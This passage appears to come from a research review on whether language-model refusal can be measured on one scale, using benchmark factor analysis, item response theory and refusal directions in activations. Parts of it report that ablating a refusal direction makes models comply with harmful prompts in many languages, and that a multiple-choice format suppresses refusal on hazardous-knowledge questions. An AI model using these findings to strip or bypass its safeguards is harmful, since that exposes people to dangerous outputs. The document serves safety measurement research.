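Two of the five benchmarks meant to test refusal of harmful requests, Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench, loaded on factors other than refusal strictness, which complicates the case for a refusal scale. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) doesn't fit neatly either. Its traits correlate at −0.56 with those on TruthfulQA, even though the refusal strictness and truthfulness factors are almost uncorrelated (0.01). AHB must therefore share something with TruthfulQA that refusal strictness does not capture.

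This two-stage method assumes that each benchmark measures one trait of its own. In an appendix, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped that assumption and fitted one to four traits directly to 5,055 prompts. They tested each version on language models left out of the fitting, a harder test than predicting hidden responses from models included in it. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood of the left-out models' responses by 14,718, adding a third improved it by 6,794, and adding a fourth by 2,286.

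Those numbers are large because the table holds about 677,000 responses. Log-loss per response fell from 0.416 with one trait to 0.394 with two and 0.384 with three. The extra traits are real features of this pool, but one trait already accounts for much of the pattern in the responses. That trait is mostly refusal strictness, with average loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

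The study's HarmBench data had 296 prompts, including 196 standard ones, so either the contextual or the copyright prompts must be missing. If the copyright prompts are missing, the close agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is easier to reconcile with the multidimensional result on HELM Safety.

### Did the scoring method create a factor?

AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which together define the contextual harm factor, are the only benchmarks in the study scored by string matching. Like the stock-phrase test that Arditi and colleagues used, this method can misclassify responses from models that refuse in unusual ways. If it misclassifies responses from the same models on both benchmarks, the two benchmarks' scores will correlate even if their prompts are unrelated.

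The correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.58, and the contextual harm factor correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness. If the benchmarks relate to strictness only through the contextual factor, strictness explains about 0.25 of the 0.58 (0.65² × 0.58). The other 0.33 must come from something else the benchmarks share that is unrelated to strictness. That could be a tendency to recognise contextual harm or an effect of the scoring.

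The content of the benchmarks gives some reason to suspect the scoring. AdvBench tests refusal of harmful requests, so it should group with HarmBench. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Health-ORSC to measure over-refusal and safe completion on health topics. A test of over-refusal should correlate negatively with tests of refusal, as OR-Bench-Hard does, but Health-ORSC correlates positively with AdvBench. This would make sense if refusal phrases earn credit on both benchmarks, or if the 200 health prompts in the analysis were ones that models should refuse.

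The other two factors also correspond to scoring methods. All four benchmarks on the strictness factor use a language model as judge, while Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA use other trained scorers. Shared scoring is a weaker explanation for these factors, because Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA use different scorers, and language-model judges would have to make very large shared errors to produce a correlation of 0.89. But these data can't fully separate the effect of a benchmark's questions from the effect of its scoring method.

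Researchers could test whether the factor is an artefact of string matching by having a language model rescore the existing AdvBench and Health-ORSC replies. If the correlation between the two benchmarks fell to about 0.25, the factor would be an artefact. If it stayed near 0.58, the benchmarks would have more in common than their scoring method. Researchers could also score the HarmBench replies by string matching and see whether HarmBench moved towards the contextual harm factor. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* dataset allows a similar check on a smaller scale. It contains 26 models' responses to benign and toxic prompts, scored by refusal phrases, and includes the original text so that a language model can rescore it.

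Until someone runs such a test, the contextual harm factor is too uncertain to count as a second kind of refusal, because it includes only two benchmarks and so amounts to little more than one unexplained correlation between them.

### How close to one dimension is close enough?

Almost no real test is exactly one-dimensional. For example, two prompts about the same drug will usually measure something in common besides a model's general strictness. Psychometricians therefore use weaker standards, including essential unidimensionality, which William Stout introduced in the 1980s.

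Local independence, the strict standard, requires zero covariance at any given trait level:

Cov(X_i, X_j | θ) = 0 for every pair of prompts i and j

Essential unidimensionality allows item responses to covary after conditioning on θ, as long as the average of |Cov(X_i, X_j | θ)| over all pairs of items approaches zero as the test grows longer.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 topics with five prompts each, and the leftover covariance between two prompts is 0.05 if they share a topic and zero otherwise. Only 200 of the 4,950 pairs share a topic, so the average leftover covariance is 0.002. With 200 such topics, it falls to 0.0002, so many small topics add little to the average. But a quarter of HarmBench's prompts concern copyright. If evaluators lengthened it in the same proportions, about 6% of the pairs would still consist of two copyright prompts, and their leftover covariance would not average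 out.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, present the best evidence that refusal responses nearly fit one dimension. They tested 61 model configurations on the MultiJail benchmark, 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages, and collected ten replies to each prompt. The largest eigenvalue, which measures variation along the strongest dimension, was 7.37 times the second largest, above their threshold of 3. After they accounted for the main trait, prompts in the same harm category had an average correlation of only 0.027, below the usual warning level of 0.2.

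MultiJail has 18 harm categories, none of them copyright, so the result is compatible with what Stewart and colleagues found. But on a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, and Zhang and colleagues call unidimensionality borderline there. Some individual correlations may also be larger than the average of 0.027 suggests, because positive and negative values can cancel out.

The choice of models is a bigger problem. The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, most of them run at several sampling settings. Sixteen of the configurations are versions of Grok, which gave unsafe replies to between 5% and 28% of prompts, while no configuration from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek exceeded 7%. When one family is much more lenient than most others, the first dimension can dominate even if the remaining models differ in more complicated ways.

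Zhang and colleagues infer from their result that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, and they cite the single refusal direction as independent validation. But neither result establishes the other. As the previous section showed, separate mechanisms would produce the same large first eigenvalue if their strengths rose and fell together across models.

### A general factor with smaller ones beside it

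A bifactor model offers a compromise between one trait and several. It gives each language model a general trait that affects every prompt and extra traits that affect only one group of prompts each:

log-odds of refusal = a_j G_m + c_j S_mt − d_j

Here G_m is model m's general refusal trait, S_mt is its extra strictness on prompts of type t, a_j and c_j are prompt j's loadings on these two traits, and d_j measures how hard it is to get a refusal on that prompt. In the usual version, all the traits are uncorrelated, so the S terms contain only the variation that the general trait doesn't explain. If the S terms have little effect on refusals, a single score works well.

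The three HarmBench correlations give a rough idea of how large the general trait could be. If two types of prompt are related only through the general trait, their correlation is the product of their correlations with it. Suppose the contextual trait is the general trait. The standard trait then correlates with it at 0.785 and the copyright trait at 0.603, so the two should correlate with each other at 0.785 × 0.603 = 0.47. The estimate from Stewart and colleagues is 0.451, which is close. (This is a description rather than a test, because three correlations leave little room for the idea to fail.)

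A total score that weights the types by their number of prompts would correlate at about 0.91 with this general trait of strictness, ignoring measurement error. The trait would therefore explain about 83% of the variance in models' total scores, even though the full set of responses needs more than one dimension.

### Related models and imperfect judges

All of these estimates treat each language model as an independent respondent, but many of the models are related. The 192 models include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen series, and some of the others are fine-tuned versions of models also in the pool. If one developer uses an unusual safety dataset for a dozen models, the effects of that dataset can look like a dimension along which models in general differ.

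Testing on left-out models doesn't solve this problem if closely related models remain in the training data. Leaving out all of a developer's models at once would better test whether a factor extends beyond the families used to find it. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that shared training within each company may have inflated the differences between OpenAI and Anthropic in their DIF results.

Judging errors matter most for models that rarely give unsafe replies. Zhang and colleagues' main judge agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of replies, but some of their models gave unsafe replies only 3% of the time, so a few errors could account for much of the difference between two such models. Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised GPT-4o mini's measured rate of unsafe replies from 6.6% to 9.7%. The three models in that comparison stayed in the same order because their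 rates were far apart.

Random error of this kind weakens correlations and makes any dimension harder to detect. Systematic error can create an apparent dimension, as string matching may have done for contextual harm.

### Ranking models by strictness

An evaluator who wants a ranking can accept some misfit, as long as models keep roughly the same order when the prompts change. If traits are normally distributed, a correlation r between two of them means that a randomly chosen pair of models has the same order on both with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. Applied to the correlations above, the formula gives:

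| Traits compared | Correlation | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 85% |
| Standard and contextual prompts | 0.785 | 79% |
| Contextual and copyright prompts | 0.603 | 71% |
| Standard and copyright prompts | 0.451 | 65% |

Guessing would give 50%. A strictness ranking based on one set of harmful requests therefore predicts the ranking on another set fairly well, and most pairs of models that switch order will have had similar scores on the first set. The ranking is a much weaker predictor of which models will withhold copyrighted text, so copyright needs its own score.

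A short test may be enough to rank the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard into one score, reversing OR-Bench-Hard so that higher scores always meant more refusal. With 25 prompts chosen to suit each model, they reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of 0.96. Without the reversal, the correlation fell to 0.79 because the over-refusal benchmark partly cancelled the other two.

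The successful version also rewards refusing benign requests, so it is not a measure of safety.

It is also uncertain whether over-refusal belongs on the same scale in other settings. According to *BioTIER* (2026), the original OR-Bench study found a strong correlation across 32 models between blocking toxic prompts and rejecting benign ones. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation across 72 models between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing benign ones (rank correlation −0.10). Most of those models rarely refused benign instructions, so their refusal rates varied less. The harmful-looking prompts in OR-Bench-Hard may reveal differences between models' refusal criteria that easier prompts do not.

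Even the order of the strictest models is hard to establish. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95. Their IRT model spread these 67 over a range of nearly five units. With 1,000 prompts, however, a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one, so the distances between such models depend on a few dozen replies and on the assumed shape of the curve. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, while 12 other models ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The benchmark therefore separates most of the models but doesn't show which of the top two is stricter.

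## Can a direction in activations supply the unit of a refusal scale?

Evaluators can roughly rank many models by strictness, but an interval scale also requires a unit. A refusal direction seems like a natural source of one, because projections onto it and steering strengths along it are real numbers.

### From an order to equal intervals

People can measure length in units because they can lay rods end to end and count them, but they have no similar way to add one model's strictness to another's. In 1964, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that an attribute can have equal intervals without such an operation, provided that it combines with a second attribute to produce outcomes that researchers can order. Under their theory, additive conjoint measurement, researchers check whether they can assign numbers to both attributes so that the sums fall in the same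 order as the outcomes. For refusal, the attributes could be a model's strictness and a prompt's harmfulness, and the outcome would be how often the model refuses the prompt.

Here is an invented table of refusal rates:

| | Mild prompt | Moderate prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| Middle model | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Strict model | 50% | 60% | 80% |

The table satisfies independence, which requires the models to rank in the same order on every prompt and the prompts to rank in the same order for every model, but it fails a stronger test, double cancellation. The lenient model refuses the moderate prompt more often than the middle model refuses the mild one (30% against 20%), so the step from mild to moderate must be larger than the step from lenient to middle. The middle model refuses the severe prompt more often than the strict model refuses the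 moderate one (70% against 60%), so the step from moderate to severe must be larger than the step from middle to strict.

If we add these steps together, the lenient model should refuse the severe prompt more often than the strict model refuses the mild one. But the lenient model refuses 45% of the time and the strict model 50%, so no set of numbers can produce this table.

If the 45% were 55%, suitable numbers would exist. The models could have the values 0, 1 and 4, and the prompts 0, 2 and 5.5. The middle model could also be at 1.5, but every model or prompt that fills a gap narrows the range of values that work. Luce and Tukey proved that if researchers can always fill the gaps, and no difference is infinitely larger than another, only the zero point and the size of the unit remain free. Under these conditions, the order of the refusal rates is enough to produce an interval scale.

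### The dispute over Rasch models

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of refusal are θ_m − b_j, which is the additive form that conjoint measurement requires. If the true refusal probabilities follow this model, they pass every cancellation test. Perline, Wright and Wainer argued on these grounds in 1979 that the Rasch model is a practical form of conjoint measurement. The model also limits the relabelling problem from the first section. An analyst can still relabel the traits 0, 1 and 2 as 0, 1 and 10, but then the prompts' curves will no longer share one shape.

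This defence does not extend to the 2PL model. When prompts differ in discrimination, their order by refusal probability can differ between language models, so independence fails. The 2PL model's better fit to the HarmBench data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is therefore evidence against an additive refusal scale for those prompts.

The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychometricians usually assume an attribute has a quantitative structure, when this is an empirical question. He also points to a paradox in the Rasch model, which is that removing error from the responses would destroy the information about distance, even though removing error from a ruler improves it. This happens because the Rasch model's distances come from randomness. On a prompt with difficulty 0, language models with traits 0 and 1 refuse 50% and 73% of the time, and we infer the distance between them from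 the gap between these rates. If the responses became less random, the rates would move towards 0% and 100%, until only the order of the language models was left.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that scientists rarely test a hypothesis in isolation. The Rasch model combines the hypothesis that the trait is quantitative with other assumptions, so a poor fit is evidence against the combination.

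Michell's objection seems stronger for the refusal data collected so far. Cancellation tests compare the true probabilities in individual cells. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have one reply per cell, and Zhang and colleagues have ten. A rate from ten replies has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, but the test above depends on differences of 5 or 10 points.

### Steering strength as a unit

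Steering might avoid this dispute because it resembles laying rods end to end. Adding 2 units of a direction and then 3 more gives the same activation as adding 5. However, the size of the unit depends on the model. Joad and colleagues used strengths of 100 in Gemma, 15 in Qwen and 2.5 in Llama, at which steering along most directions made each model refuse nearly everything. They chose these values from a coarse grid, so the strengths are only roughly equivalent, but that can't explain the 40-fold difference between Gemma and Llama. Vector length can't explain it either, since every direction had a length of one.

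This is partly because the overall size of a model's activations is arbitrary. Most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. If an engineer multiplied the initial embeddings and every layer's output by 10, the rescaling would cancel this factor. The modified model would write essentially the same text as the original, but every raw projection would be ten times as large and steering would need ten times the strength.

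Even within one model, the unit depends on the direction. When the strength rose from 10 to 30 in Gemma, the log-odds of refusing a benign prompt rose by 0.78 along the direction for unsupported requests and by 2.41 along the direction for unqualified advice, so a unit along the advice direction had about three times the effect.

### Dividing by the spread of projections

An obvious remedy is to measure projections in standard deviations. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, did this while studying why models refuse more benign requests when users express strong emotions. They trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and used the classifier's weights as the refusal direction w. For an activation h, their normalised coordinate is

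q(h) = (w · h)/σ_q

where σ_q is the standard deviation of the projections over a fixed set of ordinary requests. If σ_q is 4, an activation with projection 10 has a coordinate of 2.5. Multiplying all the activations by 10 would multiply both the projection and σ_q by 10, so the coordinate would stay at 2.5. Within one model, this gives a common scale for different changes. Researchers can say, for instance, how many standard deviations an emotional sentence moves a request towards refusal, and then steer by the same amount.

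A direction in activations does not give a common scale between models. A unit based on each model's own activations is like a temperature unit defined as one standard deviation of the local weather. That unit might be 1 degree in a tropical city and 10 degrees in a continental one, so a one-unit rise would not melt the same amount of ice in both.

The same problem appears in the earlier equation for a model with one mediator, in which the log-odds of refusal are k_m(z − c_m). If σ_m is the standard deviation of model m's projections, then z = σ_m q, and the log-odds become

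k_m σ_m (q − c_m/σ_m)

A step of one standard deviation changes the log-odds by k_m σ_m. Normalising removes the arbitrary size of the activations, but it doesn't make this product equal across models.

As a quick measure of refusal, Miao and colleagues used the log of the ratio between the probability that a reply opens with a typical refusal token and the probability that it opens with a typical compliance token. Steering by one standard deviation towards refusal raised this measure by 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.41 in Qwen3 8B. Steering along a random direction also raised it, by 0.30 and 0.26 respectively.

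In full replies, the same step raised Llama's refusal rate on benign requests from 17.19% to 23.96% and Qwen's from 6.25% to 8.85%. But in Qwen, the random direction produced the same increase, and steering away from refusal also raised the rate, to 8.33%. Qwen's differences amount to only a few requests, so the experiment doesn't show that a standard deviation along its refusal direction has any particular effect on its full replies.

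Another possible unit is the shift in activations that the same stimulus causes in each model. Miao and colleagues estimated the average shift that emotional statements cause in Llama and Qwen, limited to 32 sparse-autoencoder features aligned with the refusal direction. Subtracting 20 times this shift in Llama lowered refusals of benign emotional requests from 21.35% to 7.29%. In Qwen, subtracting 10 times the shift lowered them from 22.91% to 7.29%. Both models started and ended at nearly the same refusal rates, so one unit had roughly twice the effect in Qwen.

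Evaluators could instead define the unit by its effect, as the amount of steering along the direction that raises the log-odds of refusal by 1. This would make models comparable by construction. But the unit would come from refusal behaviour, as it does in the Rasch model, and the direction would only be a means of applying it. The definition also works only if equal increases in steering strength produce equal increases in log-odds, so the curve of refusal probability against strength must be logistic.

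### How refusal rises with steering strength

The curves that Joad and colleagues report mostly rise with steering strength and then level off, but they are not consistently logistic. Gemma's four directions for missing abilities or information come closest to a logistic curve. The table averages their effects on benign prompts.

| Steering strength | Benign prompts refused | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
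| 10 | 22% | −1.27 |
| 30 | 38.5% | −0.47 |
| 60 | 63% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 93% | 2.55 |

From each row to the next, the log-odds rise by 0.040, 0.034 and 0.050 per unit of strength. A logistic curve requires a constant rate, and these rates are reasonably close to constant for a sample of only 100 benign prompts.

Llama's curve has a different shape. Steering along the direction for treating the model as a person raised its refusal rate on benign prompts from 26% without steering to 31% at strength 1 and 85% at strength 2.5. The log-odds of refusal rose by 0.25 per unit of strength up to strength 1 and by 1.69 per unit after that, so no single logistic curve fits well.

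The choice of prompts may explain the difference. Joad and colleagues chose a mix of prompts that a model refused and prompts that it answered. If the model starts refusing the answered prompts only at a strength of about 2, the average will hardly move at low strengths and then jump. The average over many prompts can also trace a smooth logistic curve even if each prompt flips abruptly from an answer to a refusal at its own strength.

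A curve for a group of prompts therefore doesn't show how the log-odds change for any one of them. To find out, researchers would need many replies to each prompt at each steering strength. They could also use the resulting table to run a cancellation test within a single model, with steering strengths in place of the models in the invented table.

There are also exceptions to the steady rise. Joad and colleagues assumed that Gemma refused 50% of benign prompts without steering. If so, the rate fell to between 20% and 29% at strength 10 before rising again, but that assumption is probably wrong.

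The declines in Llama's refusal rate under steering with sparse-autoencoder features are harder to dismiss. Refusals of harmful prompts fell from 97% to 77% as the steering strength along the direction for incomplete requests increased from 1.0 to 1.2. Llama ended up refusing 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of harmful ones when steered along the direction for crimes. Strong steering may have garbled some replies so badly that the classifier no longer labelled them as refusals.

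A refusal direction can therefore supply a unit for changes within one model at moderate strengths, but not for the distance between two models.

### Taking the unit from a written rubric

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) takes the unit from a rubric rather than from activations or a pool of models. The researchers write a rubric for each propensity that describes levels from −3 to +3. A language model then uses the rubric to judge which range of levels leads to success on each test item. The researchers estimate a model's level θ from its successes and failures on many items. Because the ranges come from the rubric, a model's estimate does not change when other models are added to the pool.

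Their ideal-band model gives the probability of success on an item whose range runs from b_l to b_u:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here r = (b_u − b_l)/2 is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is an adjusted discrimination. The first factor is small when a model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The adjustment to a makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to 0.5 at both ends.

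Suppose a user asks about dangerous doses of a medicine, and the best reply gives general safety information but withholds some details. Let the band for refusal propensity run from −1 to 1, with a = 1. Then r = 1 and a′ = e, or about 2.72, and the probabilities are:

- At θ = 0, the probability of success is 1.
- At θ = 1, it is σ(5.44) × σ(0) / σ(2.72)² = 0.996 × 0.5 / 0.880, or about 0.57.
- At θ = 2, it is σ(8.15) × σ(−2.72) / σ(2.72)², or about 0.07, because the model usually refuses too much.

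At θ = −2, the probability is also 0.07, but there the model usually reveals too much. If a high propensity never does harm, the upper limit goes to infinity and the formula becomes the 2PL model.

### Refusing more and behaving appropriately

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that curves that only rise, like those of the 2PL model, are unsuited to propensities because both too much and too little of a propensity can be a problem. This is right if a score of 1 means that the model behaved appropriately, but if it means that the model refused, one would expect a curve that only rises.

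For example, suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are harmful, with difficulty −1, and half are benign, with difficulty 1. All have discrimination 2, and refusal follows the 2PL model.

| Refusal trait | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | All prompts refused | All prompts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0% | 6% | 56% |
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 94% | 56% |

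The refusal rate rises steadily with the trait, while the share of prompts handled correctly rises and then falls. The most lenient and the strictest model both handle 56% of prompts correctly, so this share can't measure refusal propensity. Evaluators who record refusals can keep using ordinary IRT models. They need the ideal band only when they score appropriate behaviour on prompts like the question about medicine, where a model can be too lenient or too strict.

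### What the ideal-band studies tested

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues applied their model to four propensities:

- a preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- extraversion
- ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge

They did not test refusal of harmful requests. Ultracrepidarianism comes closest, because a model that scores low on it withholds answers, but it does so because it is uncertain rather than because the answer could cause harm.

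Each propensity had about 250 multiple-choice questions. In one example, a model must choose whichever of two pots holds more money, and the red pot holds $100. If the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if it holds $200, only a strong preference does. The researchers used system prompts to push 12 models to seven levels of each propensity. In most cases, the estimated level correlated with the requested level at 0.9 or higher, although the correlation for one model's extraversion was only 0.12.

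These correlations show that the estimates usually follow the instructions, but not that the levels are evenly spaced. Estimates can also become meaningless at the ends of the scale. OpenAI's o1, when prompted to be extremely reluctant to answer, had an estimated level of −13.68, with an uncertainty of 393 in either direction.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities and 8,376 items, none of them about refusing harmful requests. Its rubrics illustrate the problem of spacing. A model with a mild bias against cooperating sets that bias aside for moderately important reasons. A model with a strong bias does so only when the stakes are extreme, and one with an extreme bias almost never does. The levels are clearly ordered, but the wording doesn't make the steps between them equal.

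Every item in the battery has a band that reaches one end of the scale, such as −2 to 3, so no single item detects both too much and too little of a propensity. Romero and colleagues had a second language model rate the items without seeing the intended bands. This model reproduced both limits exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. One level is a sixth of the scale. Both sets of bands came from the same rubrics, so the comparison tests consistency rather than accuracy. The researchers have not yet used the battery to estimate any model's propensities.

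## What activation evidence can validate in a behavioural refusal scale

A scale without equal intervals can still measure refusal. Whether it does depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcomes.

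Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, notes that no definition of validity satisfies everyone. Many psychometricians think that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores rather than to the test itself. But the causal definition is convenient here because steering and ablation experiments test causal claims.

Correlation alone does not satisfy the definition. Suppose developers who train their models to refuse strictly also remove dangerous biology from the training data. Models with high refusal rates would then tend to score low on a multiple-choice biology test. But making one of these models more likely to refuse would not change the biology it has learned, so the test would not measure refusal.

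Stewart and colleagues adopted this definition for their study of HarmBench. They considered harmful refusal a plausible attribute because an identifiable training process produces it, and they tested whether it exists by checking whether one dimension fits the responses. It did not fit, which they considered enough to reject the total score as a measure of a single attribute. They did not test whether harmful refusal causes the scores, but interpretability experiments can provide evidence about this causal condition.

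### Causes within a model and differences between models

Steering changes one internal quantity while the model's weights and the prompt stay the same. If the model then refuses more of a benchmark's prompts, the change in that quantity caused the change in its score. For a single model, steering and ablation therefore come close to a direct test of the causal condition. Psychologists have no comparable way to raise a person's intelligence by a chosen amount and repeat the test.

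Evaluators, however, use a refusal scale to compare models. As the earlier formal argument showed, a direction could control refusal in every model even if the differences between the models' scores were caused by other factors, such as how well each model recognises harm or which topics its developers cared about.

A matching experiment could help test whether steering along a refusal direction reproduces the difference between two models. Suppose model A refuses 60 of 100 prompts and model B refuses 40. Researchers could steer B until it also refuses 60, then compare the two lists of refused prompts. If the lists agreed about as well as those from two runs of the same model, steering would have reproduced the difference between A and B. If the 20 additional prompts B refused were medical questions that A answers, the models would differ in some other way too.

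Even matching lists would not show where the original difference came from. Model A might refuse more because harmful prompts have higher projections in it, or because it refuses at a lower projection, and steering model B could produce matching lists in either case.

### Models that join internal and behavioural measures

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they relate brain measurements to behaviour. In *Mind the gap*, Kievit, Romeijn and colleagues (2011) argue that this is a measurement problem, and that the usual correlations between brain and behaviour don't specify how the two are related. They translate two philosophical theories into statistical models that include both brain and behavioural data.

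According to identity theory, a psychological attribute and its neural basis are the same thing. In the corresponding model, brain measurements and test scores are all indicators of one latent attribute η:

x_k = λ_k η + error, and y_j = λ_j η + error

Here x_k is a brain measurement, y_j is a test score, and each λ is a loading. According to supervenience theory, people cannot differ in the attribute without differing in their brains, but different brain states can produce the same level of it. In this model, the brain measurements jointly determine the attribute, which then affects the test scores:

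η = Σ γ_k x_k + error, and y_j = λ_j η + error

The weight γ_k is the contribution of brain measurement k.

The two models make different predictions about refusal. Suppose researchers obtained two internal measures for each of 200 language models: how well its activations separate harmful from harmless prompts, and how readily it refuses once it has recognised harm. Suppose also that each measure correlates at 0.6 with the refusal trait. Under the identity model, both measures are indicators of the trait, so if they have nothing else in common, they should correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Under the other model, they jointly determine the trait and could be uncorrelated, in which case they would together explain 72% of its variance. A correlation near zero would therefore count against the identity model.

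Both models also imply that an internal measure's correlations with the benchmarks are proportional to the benchmarks' loadings, because the internal measure relates to the scores only through the trait. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, an internal measure that correlates at 0.6 with the trait should correlate at 0.54 with the first benchmark and 0.48 with the second. If it correlated at 0.54 and 0.10 instead, the trait could not be the only link between the internal measure and the scores.

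In such an analysis, each language model supplies only one row of data, so researchers would need activations from dozens or hundreds of models, whereas Arditi and colleagues had 13. The internal measures must also be comparable between models, and raw projections are not.

### Does an item engage refusal at all?

Activation evidence can be useful sooner for checking individual items. Psychometricians use the term "response-process evidence" for evidence about how respondents arrive at their answers. They might ask students to think aloud during a mathematics test to find out whether the students are calculating or guessing. With an open-weight language model, researchers can examine the activations behind each answer and intervene on them.

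The copyright items in HarmBench are an obvious candidate for checking against activation evidence. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and that this is probably why these items separate from the rest. They did not examine any model's activations, but ablation could test this explanation.

Suppose a model passes 80 of the 100 copyright prompts. Researchers ablate its refusal direction, confirm that it now tries to produce the texts, and find that it still passes 75 because it can't recall them. Refusal then made a difference to only about five of the 80 passes, even if the unmodified model had declined all 80 requests. On the other 75, more or less refusal would leave the score unchanged, so those items fail the causal condition for that model. (This assumes that the judges pass a failed attempt. If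 they penalise the attempt itself, the score depends more on refusal.)

Researchers have examined what happens inside models when they answer multiple-choice questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared the 3,668 multiple-choice questions of WMDP, which cover hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with open-ended versions in which the model writes its own answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 10% of the time in the open-ended format and Qwen3 8B about 1%. In the multiple-choice format, both almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused when open-ended, and they answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

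In Llama, the cosine similarity between the model's activations and a refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for questions that the model refused more than half the time in the open-ended format. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. A reference set of harmful prompts had a similarity of 0.34. The results for Qwen showed the same pattern but were much weaker, and they came from fewer than 70 often-refused questions.

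A lower similarity is not conclusive, because a change of format alters activations in many ways. Ablation gives more direct evidence. Removing the direction from Llama lowered its refusals of open-ended questions but left its choice of multiple-choice answers almost unchanged, so the multiple-choice score depended little on the refusal direction. Spagliardi and colleagues estimated a "latent safety ability" from WMDP's biology questions, and this result is another reason not to treat that ability as refusal propensity.

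A low projection on its own can mean either that the prompt has nothing to do with refusal or that the model is lenient and fails to react to a prompt that others refuse. An evaluator who dropped every item with a low projection would remove the items that expose lenient models. The WMDP comparison avoids this problem because the same model refused the same question in another format. Without such a comparison, researchers would need to check whether the item engages refusal in at least some other models.

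### Do projections predict difficulty?

Activations could also help explain why some prompts are more difficult than others. In IRT, a prompt is difficult if only strict models refuse it. If models differ only in their refusal thresholds, the earlier formal argument gives b_j = −k z_j, where b_j is the prompt's difficulty, z_j its projection and k the common positive slope. Difficulty should therefore fall linearly as projection rises. Researchers could test this by plotting estimated difficulties against projections and checking whether the points fall near a line.

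Epifantsev and colleagues asked Llama each open-ended question ten times and sorted the questions into three groups: never refused, refused one to five times, and refused more than five times. The average similarity of Llama's activations to the refusal direction rose from each group to the next. In the multiple-choice format, the averages were similar across the three groups. They computed the direction from a different dataset, so the rise is not an artefact of that computation.

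A question's IRT difficulty depends on the responses of many models, so it differs from how often one model refuses the question. A stronger test would compare projections from several open-weight models with difficulties estimated from a separate pool of models. If the two groups overlapped, a model's own refusals would influence both the projections and the difficulties.

The test would also need to control for how dangerous the prompts are, because a direction that only represented danger might predict difficulty well. If projections still predicted difficulty among prompts that human raters considered equally dangerous, they would be stronger evidence about the refusal process.

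### One refusal direction in fourteen languages

Evaluators who include different kinds of prompt in one test assume that the same process produces refusals to all of them. Translation makes this assumption easier to examine because only the language of the request changes. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction found in one language works in others.

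"Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages" translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. It used Arditi and colleagues' method to find a refusal direction in each language, then tested interventions with these directions on 572 harmful prompts per language in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. WildGuard classified the replies after they were machine-translated back into English.

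Ablating the English direction made every model comply much more often in the other languages. In the three models tested with German, Chinese and Thai directions, ablating any one of these brought compliance close to or above 90% in all the languages where the models normally refused reliably. Adding a direction had the opposite effect. When the English direction was added to Gemma 2 9B, the model complied with no harmful requests in most languages. The directions from different languages also had high cosine similarities with one another.

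Yoruba was the exception because the models often complied in Yoruba before any intervention. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, but did not make refusal reliable.

These interventions are good evidence that refusals in many languages depend on a common component. They don't show that it is the only component, since ablating one necessary part of a process can stop the whole process. The prompts were also translations of the same set, so some of the similarity between directions may come from shared subject matter.

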